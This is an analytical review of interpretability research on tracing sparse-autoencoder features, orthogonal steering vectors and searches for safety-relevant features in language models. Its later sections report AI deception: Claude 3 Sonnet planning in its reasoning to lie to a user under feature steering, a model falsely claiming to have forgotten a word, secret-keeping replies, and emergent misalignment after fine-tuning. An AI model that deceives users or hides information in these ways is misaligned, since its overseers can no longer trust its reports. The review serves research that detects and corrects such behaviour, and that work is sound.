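Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired every feature in one layer of Gemma 2 with exactly one in the next, choosing the pairing that minimised the total squared distance between the paired features' weights. Decoder directions have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, and minimising the total is the same as maximising the total cosine. They got better matches by first multiplying each decoder direction by the feature's firing threshold, because activation vectors grow longer with depth and the thresholds grow with them.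 Even so, a language model that compared the features' descriptions rated almost none of the pairs in the early layers as having the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after the tenth layer.

A one-to-one pairing cannot represent a feature that splits in two. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) therefore let several features share a match in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they found the highest decoder cosine with any feature in three other dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer, one for the MLP output and one for the attention output.

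| Closest match in the earlier stream | Closest match in the MLP or attention output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer passed the feature on |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine does not explain the feature |

Laptev and colleagues set the cut-off between high and low cosines separately for each layer. In layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for measurements in particle physics had a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets. Its cosine with its best match in the earlier residual stream, a feature for dark matter detection experiments, was only 0.3. They interpret the layer 7 feature as processed, though a cosine of 0.3 could equally suggest that the MLP created it.

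Laptev and colleagues checked the matches by looking at which ones were active when a feature fired. In Gemma, the largest group, labelled "From nowhere", contained features that fired when none of their matches did. They then removed matched features from the activations to see whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the exact angle was informative. But after a removal, a feature was often as likely to stay active with no active match as to switch off. They conclude that their method misses some causes.

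### Testing combinations of features

To measure how many causes following features by angle misses, Droste and colleagues trained three SAEs on Pythia 160M. One was trained on the residual stream after layer 7, one on the MLP output of layer 8 and one on the residual stream after layer 8. They call the features of these SAEs state, update and target features, respectively. They then looked for triples in which a state feature s and an update feature u jointly predict a target feature t.

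Since there are far too many triples to test, they recorded only the 64 strongest features in each dictionary for each token, over 20 million tokens. They measured how much the MLP changed each target by encoding the stream with and without the MLP output. For each token, they kept the triples with the largest product of three numbers: the strength of the state feature, the strength of the update feature and the change in the target. This gave 199 million candidates. After discarding those with too little data, among others, they had 262,735. They then ranked the triples by an interaction score:

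(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / SD(t)

Here E[t | s, u] is the target's average strength on tokens where both s and u are active, E[t] is its average strength over all tokens, and SD(t) is the standard deviation of its strength. The score is high if the target is stronger when s and u are active together than expected from their separate contributions.

Suppose s and u each occur on 10% of tokens, independently, and each adds 0.6 to the target's reading. If the target fires only when the reading exceeds 1, its strength is 0.2 when both are present and zero otherwise. The score is then (0.2 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.002)/0.02, or about 8. If the target has no threshold, its strength is 0.6 with one feature and 1.2 with both, so the score is (1.2 − 0.66 − 0.66 + 0.12)/0.25, or 0.

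The final step was an ablation. On tokens where s and u were both active, Droste and colleagues subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the resulting stream again and computed

A = (E[t | s, u] − E[t′ | s, u]) / SD(t)

where t′ is the target's strength after the ablation. They called an effect strong if A was at least 2 or at most −2, a change of two standard deviations in either direction.

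### High precision, low recall

Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had strong effects. The results show how well a search by cosine would have found them. Precision is the share of selected triples that had strong effects, and recall is the share of those 38,125 triples that the search selected.

| Selected triples | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update–target cosine of at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
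| Update–target cosine of at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| All triples | 262,735 | 14.5% | 100% |

An update feature close to the target was nearly five times as likely as average to have a strong effect on it, as expected if the MLP writes the target's direction straight into the residual stream. But only 2,254 of the 38,125 strong triples had such a close update feature. Another 2,321 had a state feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the target. In the remaining 88.0%, both cosines were below 0.7, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4. In most strong triples, the target had a cosine near zero with the state feature and a moderate cosine with the update feature.

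A cosine threshold can miss a contribution because the target has several parts. If a target direction is the sum of n orthogonal contributions of equal size, its cosine with each is 1/√n. This is 0.58 for three contributions, which is below the higher threshold, and 0.38 for seven, which is below the lower one. Removing any one contribution could still switch off a target that activates only when all of them are present.

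Droste and colleagues also describe most strong transitions as interactions that depend on the state feature. The ablation doesn't establish this, because it removes only the update feature and never compares tokens with and without the state feature. In the example with no threshold, s and u do not interact, but removing u still lowers the target by 0.6, or 2.4 standard deviations, which is enough to count as a strong transition.

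The path from the update feature to the target is also simpler than the word "interaction" suggests. After the ablation, the stream goes straight into the target's encoder, with no further layer of the model in between. As long as the target stays active, its strength therefore falls by

f (e · d)

where f is the update feature's strength, d its decoder direction and e the target's encoder direction. Decoder cosine leaves out f and replaces e with the target's decoder direction, which can be far from its encoder direction. An update feature with a strength of 20 and a dot product of 0.3 with the target's encoder changes the target by 6, more than one with a strength of 5 and a dot product of 0.9. Some of the missed triples may thus be direct writing that the decoder angle fails to reveal. Comparing update decoders with target encoders would also require only the weights, and Laptev and colleagues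 describe earlier work that links features across layers with such products.

In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues did remove state features, and measured the effect on the paired update features in the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. The effect was strong in 91.9% of pairs, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the MLP computes many update features from particular state features, although the pairs were chosen for their high rank. The experiment tests only the step from s to u, not whether s and u combine to produce t.

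Two standard deviations also seems a low threshold for features that rarely fire, given the median of 40.6. The SAEs allowed 100 of 33,024 features to fire on each token, so an average feature fired on about 0.3% of tokens. If such a feature always fires at the same strength, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 5.5% of that strength, and a drop of only 11% counts as a strong effect. Recall might be higher with a stricter threshold if the largest effects come mainly from close update features.

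### The weaker result in Gemma

Cosine did better in the same analysis of layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using Google's pretrained SAEs. Of 12,139 strong triples, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7, compared with 88.0% in Pythia, and 18.9% had both below 0.4. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the strong ones, but the 30,000 with the highest state–target cosines included only 13.8%, about the same as 30,000 chosen at random from all 231,198 triples.

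Droste and colleagues ablated only the 30,000 triples with the highest interaction scores, so these percentages do not measure recall over all the triples. Nobody knows how many of the other 201,198 have strong effects or what their cosines are. The Pythia figures cover every triple that survived the filtering, but the filtering may have removed real transitions.

With only one pair of layers from each model, we also can't tell whether the difference comes from the models, the depth or the SAEs. The SAEs could matter a great deal, because the Pythia dictionaries came from a single random seed, and SAEs trained with different seeds can share fewer than half their features. Cho and colleagues also found that the effects of ablating features that respond to a single word differed more between families of SAEs than between models of different sizes within a family. Both of Droste and colleagues'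 experiments leave out updates from attention, which can bring in information from other tokens.

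## Orthogonal directions that produce the same behaviour

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a blog post by Jacob G-W (2024), reports more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each make the same language model write code. This is evidence against the assumption, made when tracing causes by angle, that directions with the same effect lie close together.

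The work began with a single steering vector from an earlier method that needs no labelled examples. That method adds a vector of fixed length at one layer and adjusts its direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, adding one such vector of length 7 at layer 8 made the model respond in Python.

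Jacob G-W used gradient descent to search for vectors that were orthogonal to an original vector, v₀, but had the same effect when added at layer 8. The search adjusted each vector to bring the layer-16 activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens, as close as possible to those produced by adding v₀. After each step, the algorithm removed any component that lay along v₀ or along a vector it had already found, so each new vector was orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

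The effect weakened gradually down the list:

| Position in the list | What the vector does |
|---|---|
| Up to about 700 | The model writes code, and its next-token probabilities nearly match those under v₀ |
| About 700 to 900 | Mostly code, sometimes in other languages such as JavaScript, with some failures towards the end |
| From about 1,030 | Mostly no code |
| From about 1,300 | Mostly refusals, which is how the model normally answers the test request |
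| After 1,558 | Nothing, because the search returns vectors with almost no length |

The evidence is informal because most of the vectors were judged by reading the model's answers, many of which were broken fragments of code, and probabilities were compared at only one token position of one prompt. The new vectors also had to be much longer than the original, with a length of about 20 rather than 7. Some of them were shortened to 7, and these stopped working.

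Jacob G-W suggested that the model might store common concepts such as code many times over, in which case rarer behaviours should have fewer vectors. But a vector that made the model talk like an alien species and one that made it set science problems each seemed to have about 800 orthogonal counterparts too. This suggests that the count depends more on the layers between 8 and 16 than on the behaviour. G-W also considered that the vectors might be artificial inputs that never occur when the model runs normally. Their length fits this idea, although the search did not penalise length. A test would be to have the model write code without steering and measure whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. Until someone does this, the vectors are evidence of how later layers respond to steering, but not of which directions the model uses without it.

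### A small share of one direction

Commenters on the post proposed that only one direction, d, really matters and that every code vector contains a little of it. Geometry limits how much each can contain. If u₁, …, uₙ are orthogonal unit vectors, their squared cosines with the unit vector d add up to at most 1, because each is the share of d's squared length that lies along that vector. If every cosine is at least δ, then

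nδ² ≤ 1

For 800 vectors, the cosine δ with d can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, which is an angle of 88 degrees. A vector of length 20 with this cosine pushes the activations 0.71 along d and almost 20 in other directions. The original vector, at length 7, would need a cosine of 0.10 to push equally far along d. A long enough vector can therefore push the activations as far along d as a shorter vector that is better aligned with d.

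This account requires the later layers to respond strongly to d and hardly at all to at least 799 other dimensions. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this, since they found that a few dimensions account for most of the effect on the next token for a given input. But their measure applies to small pushes, and a push of 20 is not small here.

In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between d and a random vector has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one random vector in 18 has a cosine above 0.035. If a cosine of 0.035 is enough, as this account implies, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code. A few hundred random vectors would be enough to test this.

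Averaging the first two code vectors produced code only some of the time, and averaging the first three or the first 20 did not produce it at all. If the push along d were what produced code, an average should work at least as well as a single vector. Averaging n of the vectors leaves that push at 0.71, because each contributes equally to it, while the other components partly cancel.

A commenter objected that these averages were too short. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is about 7 for eight vectors. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, the model wrote code again. The simplest version of the account still can't explain why the unscaled averages failed, because they already pushed as far along d as a single vector does. Rescaling made them push √n times as far.

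The rescaled averages do suggest that the vectors' effects add up. In a rescaled average of nine vectors, each contributes a length of 6.7, which is too short to work alone. If such averages work, the vectors probably aren't 800 separate triggers, as they would be if each stood for a different token common in code, as another commenter suggested. The two results are consistent if the vectors share an effect that also depends on the total length of the added vector. Normalisation could be one reason length matters, because adding a long vector reduces the prompt's share of the stream and so weakens the prompt's effect on later layers.

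### Later layers that bring pushes together

A nonlinear function can turn orthogonal inputs into almost parallel outputs, so the effects of the code vectors might converge as they pass through the network. One commenter steered the model with each vector while it processed a question about feeding a cat. At layer 16, the activations under the first vector had high cosine similarity with those under most of the others, though the similarity was lower for vectors near the end of the list. The cosine similarities were low under random vectors.

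The search selected vectors that matched at layer 16, so some convergence was inevitable. The comparison shows that the match also holds for an unrelated question, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations, because layers that ignored everything except d would also produce nearly parallel activations.

Vectors that nobody selected for convergence are better evidence. For each behaviour, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors derived from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for methods that steer at every layer. The methods' vectors had low cosine similarity with one another, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched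 the same target.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three steering vectors for refusal, each from a different training method, at the same layer of the same model. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they identified the connections between model components that carried its effect, and about a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of it. About 90% or more of a smaller set of connections for one vector was also in a larger set for another. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others, whereas random sets twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

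These vectors were not orthogonal, since a cosine of 0.10 is about five standard deviations above chance in the models Cheng and colleagues used. The vectors may share a small component that produces the behaviour, as the code vectors might. The study also covered only refusal. Without a vector for an unrelated behaviour, it is hard to tell how many of the shared connections are specific to refusal and how many would carry the effect of any vector added at that layer.

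In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve two models' mathematics. Vectors at many different layers gave similar gains. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when the change made by an early layer's vector reached a later layer, it was nearly orthogonal to that layer's own vector. Yet at the end of the network, the average changes caused by the vectors from all but the last layer had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The change caused by the last layer's vector had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others, and that vector worked mainly by changing the first word of the answer.

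Citing the code vectors, they also trained substitutes at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original vectors. Neither performed as well as the original. So a behaviour does not automatically have hundreds of equally good orthogonal vectors. An improvement in mathematics may also be harder to reproduce with an orthogonal vector than a switch to writing code, because a code vector only has to push the model far enough to start a program.

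### Whether behaviour can identify a steering vector

If many vectors have the same effect, we cannot tell from the effect which of them represents a concept in the model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) states this as a proposition about the Jacobian J. A small push along a steering vector v changes the output scores in proportion to Jv. If z is in the null space of J, then Jz = 0 and J(v + z) = Jv, so adding z to v does not change the effect. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

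Some of these directions can be orthogonal to v. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two coordinates, the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect because their difference, (1, −1), sums to zero. This is the pattern that cancelled before it reached the muscles in the motor cortex example. The code vectors would be a larger example of this if they share a component along d and the later layers ignore the rest.

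The algebra is correct, but two of its conditions may fail in a real model. First, J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each dimension of the stream, so in a model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions, its null space could contain only zero. Every direction would then have some effect, though many of the effects might be small. Second, J differs from prompt to prompt, and a vector is safe to add only if it is in the null space for every prompt. Sarkar and Deka estimated, very roughly, that most dimensions matter for some inputs.

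Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether adding an orthogonal vector to a steering vector changes its effect. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, with steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered with each vector alone, then with the same vector plus a random orthogonal vector of length one, and scored the resulting texts with classifiers. They treated the two as equivalent if the average scores differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. The differences averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In a further test with 50 random directions per trait, the average difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the ten combinations of model and trait, and was above 0.2 in three of them.

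The added vector had length one, however long v was. A short addition to a long vector hardly changes it, so a small difference in behaviour does not show that later layers ignore the added direction. An appendix reports a better test, in which the orthogonal vector is as long as v. Adding this vector changed the output scores 85% to 105% as much as adding v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama, whereas a vector in the null space would have left them unchanged.

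The paper nevertheless counts this as support, because the scores moved less than when a random vector of the same length replaced v. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If v and the random vector have unrelated effects of equal size, replacement should move the scores √2 times as far as addition, so the ratio of addition to replacement should be about 0.71. In Qwen, the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73, roughly as expected if the orthogonal vectors had ordinary effects.

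Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the classifier scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were 123 degrees apart and the scores differed by 0.19. This might mean that very different vectors have the same effect, but it could also mean that neither had much effect on sentiment, since the reported differences are between the two steered conditions, not between either one and the unsteered model.

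Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by measuring how many dimensions the activations occupied over 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen, and treated the rest as having no effect. But later layers may still use a dimension along which activations rarely vary. Also, with one activation vector per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 dimensions of variation in any model. They acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimated space is the null space in their proof.

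Their practical conclusion is still reasonable. A vector that reliably produces honest answers may not be the model's own representation of honesty, because vectors with quite different directions may produce the same answers. The proposition and the code vectors both support this conclusion, but the experiments do not show that adding most orthogonal directions is harmless.

### Orthogonal but not independent

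If two directions are orthogonal, pushing the activations along one doesn't change their dot product with the other at that layer. This is no longer guaranteed once the next layer processes the result.

Adding a vector along one direction can change the next layer's input along an orthogonal direction through normalisation alone. Suppose the residual stream has length 20 and a component of 10 along some direction, which becomes 0.5 after dividing by the length. Adding a vector of length 20 that is orthogonal to both the stream and that direction raises the stream's length to 28.3. The component is still 10, but after normalisation it is only 0.35, so the next layer receives a component about 30% smaller.

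Other nonlinear functions can make one direction's effect depend entirely on another. Suppose p and q are coordinates along two orthogonal directions, and a later unit computes ReLU(p + q − 1). Raising p from 0 to 1 leaves the unit's output at 0 if q is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if q is 1. Raising q can therefore allow p to affect the output without changing p itself. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that intervening on one of two orthogonal directions can change how strongly later layers represent the other.

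Less overlap between directions can still reduce interference. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves a bound on the error in a model's output after intervening on one feature, assuming the model represents its input as a sparse sum of features. In a small numerical example, the error fell as the features became more nearly orthogonal. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making the vectors for different traits orthogonal before steering with several at once, but notes that this does not eliminate interference. For warmth and sycophancy, part of the difficulty was that almost none of the training examples were warm without also being sycophantic, even after the correction.

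Two vectors can also be orthogonal at one layer but not at another. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between vectors for different tones and found that the same pair could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The choice of layer therefore determines how the vectors interfere, but does not remove the interference.

If orthogonal directions were independent, steering vectors with cosines near zero should affect each other's behaviours least. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this with seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models. At each of seven depths, Raj steered with every vector and measured the change in the other six behaviours, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between the cosine and the change was 0.29, so vectors that pointed the same way were somewhat more likely to raise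 each other's behaviours. But the correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04, no better than chance. The changes averaged only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points at six of the seven depths, so noise may have hidden a weak relationship.

Training can also link two behaviours in a way that the angle between their vectors does not reflect. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about an invented character that loves both owls and acacia trees. The trained model still expressed neither preference. They then extracted a steering vector for each preference. When they steered with the owl vector at the most effective layer and strength, the model named the acacia as its favourite tree in 6 of 10 answers. The same procedure never produced this answer in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

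To test whether overlap between the owl and acacia vectors explained the link between the two behaviours, Hahm and colleagues subtracted the overlap from the owl vector, making the two exactly orthogonal, and steered the model again. The model then chose the acacia in up to 7 of 10 answers. With two other invented characters, whose paired behaviours included a wish to conquer humanity and discouraging users' friendships, the second behaviour appeared in up to 8 and 6 of 10 answers, compared with 9 and 7 before the subtraction. The link clearly survived the removal of the overlap, but the small changes mean little because each figure is the best result from a search over 32 layers and several steering strengths, with only ten questions per setting.

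Later layers may have learned to turn owl-related activity into a preference for acacias. Alternatively, the corrected owl vector may still have contained another direction that produces that preference, since the researchers removed only the one they had extracted. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

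## Searching near a known safety feature

Safety researchers often have one direction for a behaviour that worries them and want to find others. They can search near it in four steps:

1. Choose a seed, which can be a dictionary feature, a probe or a steering vector.
2. Compute the cosine between the seed and every decoder direction in the dictionary, and keep the features with the highest values.
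3. Label each neighbour by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.
4. Steer with each neighbour or ablate it, and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

If researchers stop after labelling the features they find, they can end up with many that respond to text about deception but none that make the model deceive.

### The search in Claude 3 Sonnet

Neighbour search was one of several methods that Templeton and colleagues used to find safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionaries had too many features to inspect one by one. They mainly used targeted prompts, giving the model a text about a concept and looking at which features fired most strongly. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such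 as Machu Picchu.

The strongest features on a single prompt often concern punctuation or syntax. Templeton and colleagues therefore used sets of prompts, and kept features that fired on all of them but not on contrasting prompts. To find a feature for unsafe code, they fitted a linear classifier to feature activity on secure and vulnerable programs. They say that looking at nearest neighbours uncovered some interesting features, but they do not report how many, or whether it uncovered more than the other methods did.

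They also ranked features by attribution, which estimates how much each feature affects the model's choice between two next tokens. Attribution is the feature's strength multiplied by the gradient along its decoder direction, as in the earlier formula for the effect of removing a feature. In the Kobe Bryant example, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest effects when ablated, compared with three of the ten most active features. Across the case studies, attribution correlated with the effect of ablation at 0.8.

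Templeton and colleagues do not report the same comparison for a seed's nearest neighbours. The neighbours would probably do worse, because closeness does not depend on the gradient or on how strongly each feature is active. However, attribution requires a prompt on which the behaviour occurs and two tokens that represent the choice. A researcher who has never seen the model deceive anyone may have neither, but could still search near a deception feature.

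The combined search found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias and security flaws, among others. Some of them changed the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum natural strength, the model wrote in its reasoning that it planned to lie to the user.

Another case shows how a search by closeness or by label could miss a useful feature. Researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it said it had, which is impossible for a transformer with the word still in its input. Just before the answer, a feature for inner conflict was active. When the researchers amplified it, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The neighbours they describe for the inner-conflict feature concern tradeoffs,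 opposing principles and guilt, not honesty, so someone who started from either feature might not have found the other.

Templeton and colleagues warn that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". A model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies, and they expect any model trained on many stories of betrayal to have features for betrayal. They think it is more important to find out when such features activate than whether they exist.

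They also built directions from the same few examples they had used to find certain features, by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most did not steer the model as expected. A direction built from a handful of examples may therefore be a poor starting point for such a search.

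### Finding refusal features near a refusal direction

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used closeness to narrow down the candidate features before testing them. They computed a refusal direction for Gemma 2 2B and another for Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. In every layer, they kept the ten features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with the refusal direction. They then used attribution to estimate how much each remaining feature affected the first token of the reply, and selected the top 20 across all layers.

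They compared the selection methods by intervening on the features each one selected and measuring whether the model's responses to harmful requests changed. The two-step method worked in both models, while cosine similarity alone worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Attribution alone did poorly and often selected irrelevant features, because it used only the first token and a refusal develops over many tokens.

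The result in Gemma is weaker evidence against closeness than it seems. When Yeo and colleagues selected by cosine alone, they ranked features from all layers together, which they suspect favoured the layer the refusal direction came from. The two-step method took ten features from every layer, so it differed in how it treated layers as well as in using attribution. A fairer comparison would have selected by cosine within each layer and left out only the attribution step.

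They also chose the features using the same prompts they tested them on, so the results show that the method can find features that affect refusal, but not how well those features would work on new prompts. In their limitations, they call the restriction to features near the refusal direction "potentially suboptimal", because the method can only be as good as that direction.

Some of the selected features represented harm and others represented refusal. Yeo and colleagues repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and these influenced refusal much more than the features that appeared in only some. Yeo and colleagues interpret the category-specific features as representing kinds of harm, which influence refusal through the shared features. Intervening on the harm features changed the activity of the refusal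 features by about half in both models, while intervening on much larger random sets of features changed it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. A feature can therefore lie near the refusal direction because it represents a reason to refuse.

### The apology that never came

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it lacks the information. Qwen3-1.7B responded to 784 questions, and Kazei trained probes to tell its refusals from its wrong answers. Kazei then ranked the 32,768 features of an SAE for the last layer in three ways, including by how closely each feature's decoder direction aligned with the refusal direction.

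One feature, which promotes words such as "Sorry" and "Oops", was among the top twenty on all three lists and fired on 97% of refusals. The model's refusals did not contain apologies, and steering with the feature never made a reply begin with one, although anyone labelling it would probably call it a refusal feature. The steering test counted only apologetic openings, so the feature might still have some other effect.

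The refusals nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and another feature, number 2191, promotes the word "as" in several languages. Feature 2191 was the only one in the top eight on all three lists. It fired on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers. Kazei steered with it on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, and in all 30 cases the most likely first token became the start of a refusal.

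However, only about a third of such replies ended as refusals. In the rest, the model began as if to refuse and then answered anyway. Writing the refusal's opening words into the reply, without any steering, had the same result. The feature therefore seems to control how the reply begins, not whether the model goes on to refuse.

Feature 2191 had a cosine of only 0.16 or 0.25 with the refusal probe, depending on which questions Kazei used to train the probe. Both values are far above chance, but a search with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the feature. A search by rank would have found it, since few features were closer to the probe.

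The choice of seed also matters. Kazei trained another direction directly to make refusal openings more likely, and its cosine with feature 2191 was 0.64. Directions derived from the data, such as the probe and the difference between the class averages, had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.27 with these two. They separated refusals from wrong answers well but needed stronger steering to produce the refusal opening. To find features that cause a behaviour, it may be better to start from a direction trained to cause it than from a probe trained to detect it.

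Closeness to a probe can still help find features that other rankings miss. In a sentiment task, Liu and colleagues found that the features closest to a probe consistently appeared near the top of rankings based on how features activate. They agree partly because the rankings and the probe used the same activations. Several low-ranked features were also close to the probe. Liu and colleagues suggest that these features came from a broader feature that had split, and that they could steer the model well even though they activated weakly.

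### Whether crowding predicts steerability

Khan and colleagues found that steering tended to be easier with features in crowded neighbourhoods, which could also guide a search. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours. The rank correlation between crowding and the steering strength required was between −0.29 and −0.55 in five of the six settings they tested in Gemma 2, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

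They had already narrowed the field before measuring this. They kept the 300 features whose firing rates differed most between safety-related and neutral prompts, then discarded those whose steering hardly changed the next-token probabilities. Their controls support a real, if modest, association among the remaining features:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the measurements among the features 1,000 times | 95% of shuffled correlations were smaller than about 0.2 |
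| Use a dictionary four times as large | The correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.29 |
| Drop the two features that needed the strongest steering in one layer | The correlation was −0.47, compared with −0.51 |
| Require a rise in refusals of 5, 15 or 20 percentage points instead of 10 | The correlations were stable |
| Predict from the effect of one weak push instead | The correlation was −0.34, compared with −0.44 for crowding |

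On features held out of the fit, Khan and colleagues' models explained at most 7% of the variance in the logarithm of the required strength, and in some settings did worse than guessing the average. They also measured refusal crudely, by searching for set phrases, and this method missed more than 40% of the refusals in a check of 160 texts. They argue that this noise probably made the measured association weaker than the real one.

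The study's most important omission is a control for closeness to the refusal direction, which could explain the association by itself. Comparing crowded and isolated features that are equally close to the refusal direction would show whether crowding matters beyond that closeness. Testing other behaviours would also help show this, since the study tested only refusal. For now, crowding may help a researcher decide which candidates to steer first.

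### Choosing features by their effects

Other studies select features by the effects of steering with them rather than by their angles. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence those in later layers.

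Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B prompts containing a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, then asked for the word. They counted a reply as deceptive if it did not reveal the secret. Starting from words in the prompt such as "private" and "confidential", they followed the connections between features to the output and noted any features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept only the 112 features that, when steered, turned a deceptive reply into an honest one or the reverse.

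They then steered with the ten features that occurred most often. Steering against these features turned every deceptive reply into an honest one. Steering toward them made 21% of honest replies deceptive, but it also made 50% of deceptive replies honest, the opposite of what a deception feature should do. Strong steering may have disrupted the model's ability to follow the instruction.

The top ten features had more effect than 100 random groups of ten, but Lim and colleagues drew those groups from the other deception features on their list. The comparison shows that the most common deception features had more effect than the rest, but it doesn't show whether deception features have more effect than unrelated ones. A model that keeps a secret because it was instructed to is also behaving much as an ordinary assistant should, so the features may concern confidentiality more than deception.

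This procedure avoids selecting features that describe deception but do nothing, at least on the prompts tested. It can still miss features, because the search began from a few words about secrecy and people chose which connections to record. For example, it might never find features for a lie told without such words.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) starts from a change in the model instead of a word. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave, and looks for features whose activity increased. It counts a feature as causally relevant if steering towards it increases misbehaviour in the original model and steering away from it reduces misbehaviour in the fine-tuned one. A feature for a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o had both effects.

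Features chosen for their effects may not look related to safety. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) ranked features by the gradient of an objective for safer replies. Only four of the top ten activated strongly on text about safety. A researcher who discarded features whose labels seemed unrelated to safety could have missed the other six.

### Misalignment directions from different fine-tunes

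If misaligned models shared a direction, a researcher could find it in one model and use it to detect or correct misalignment in another. The best evidence for a shared direction comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

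*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that the datasets in that work were similar, since they all contained bad answers to requests for advice. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the directions from advice and general chat datasets were again close. But their cosine similarities with directions from code datasets were low at every layer, and sometimes negative.

The difference also mattered when the researchers ablated the directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but ablating the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased it.

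Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also found a shared direction in three versions of Qwen2.5-14B trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

Nadaf's other results suggest that code and advice have more in common than the fine-tuned directions show. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same replies through the model twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations defined a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas, including code. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008, pairs of these subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. The overlap was similar for all six pairs.

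These findings may be compatible. A model could represent a reckless speaker similarly whether the subject is code or medicine, while fine-tuning on insecure code changes the model mainly in other ways. The studies also used different models, so the question remains open.

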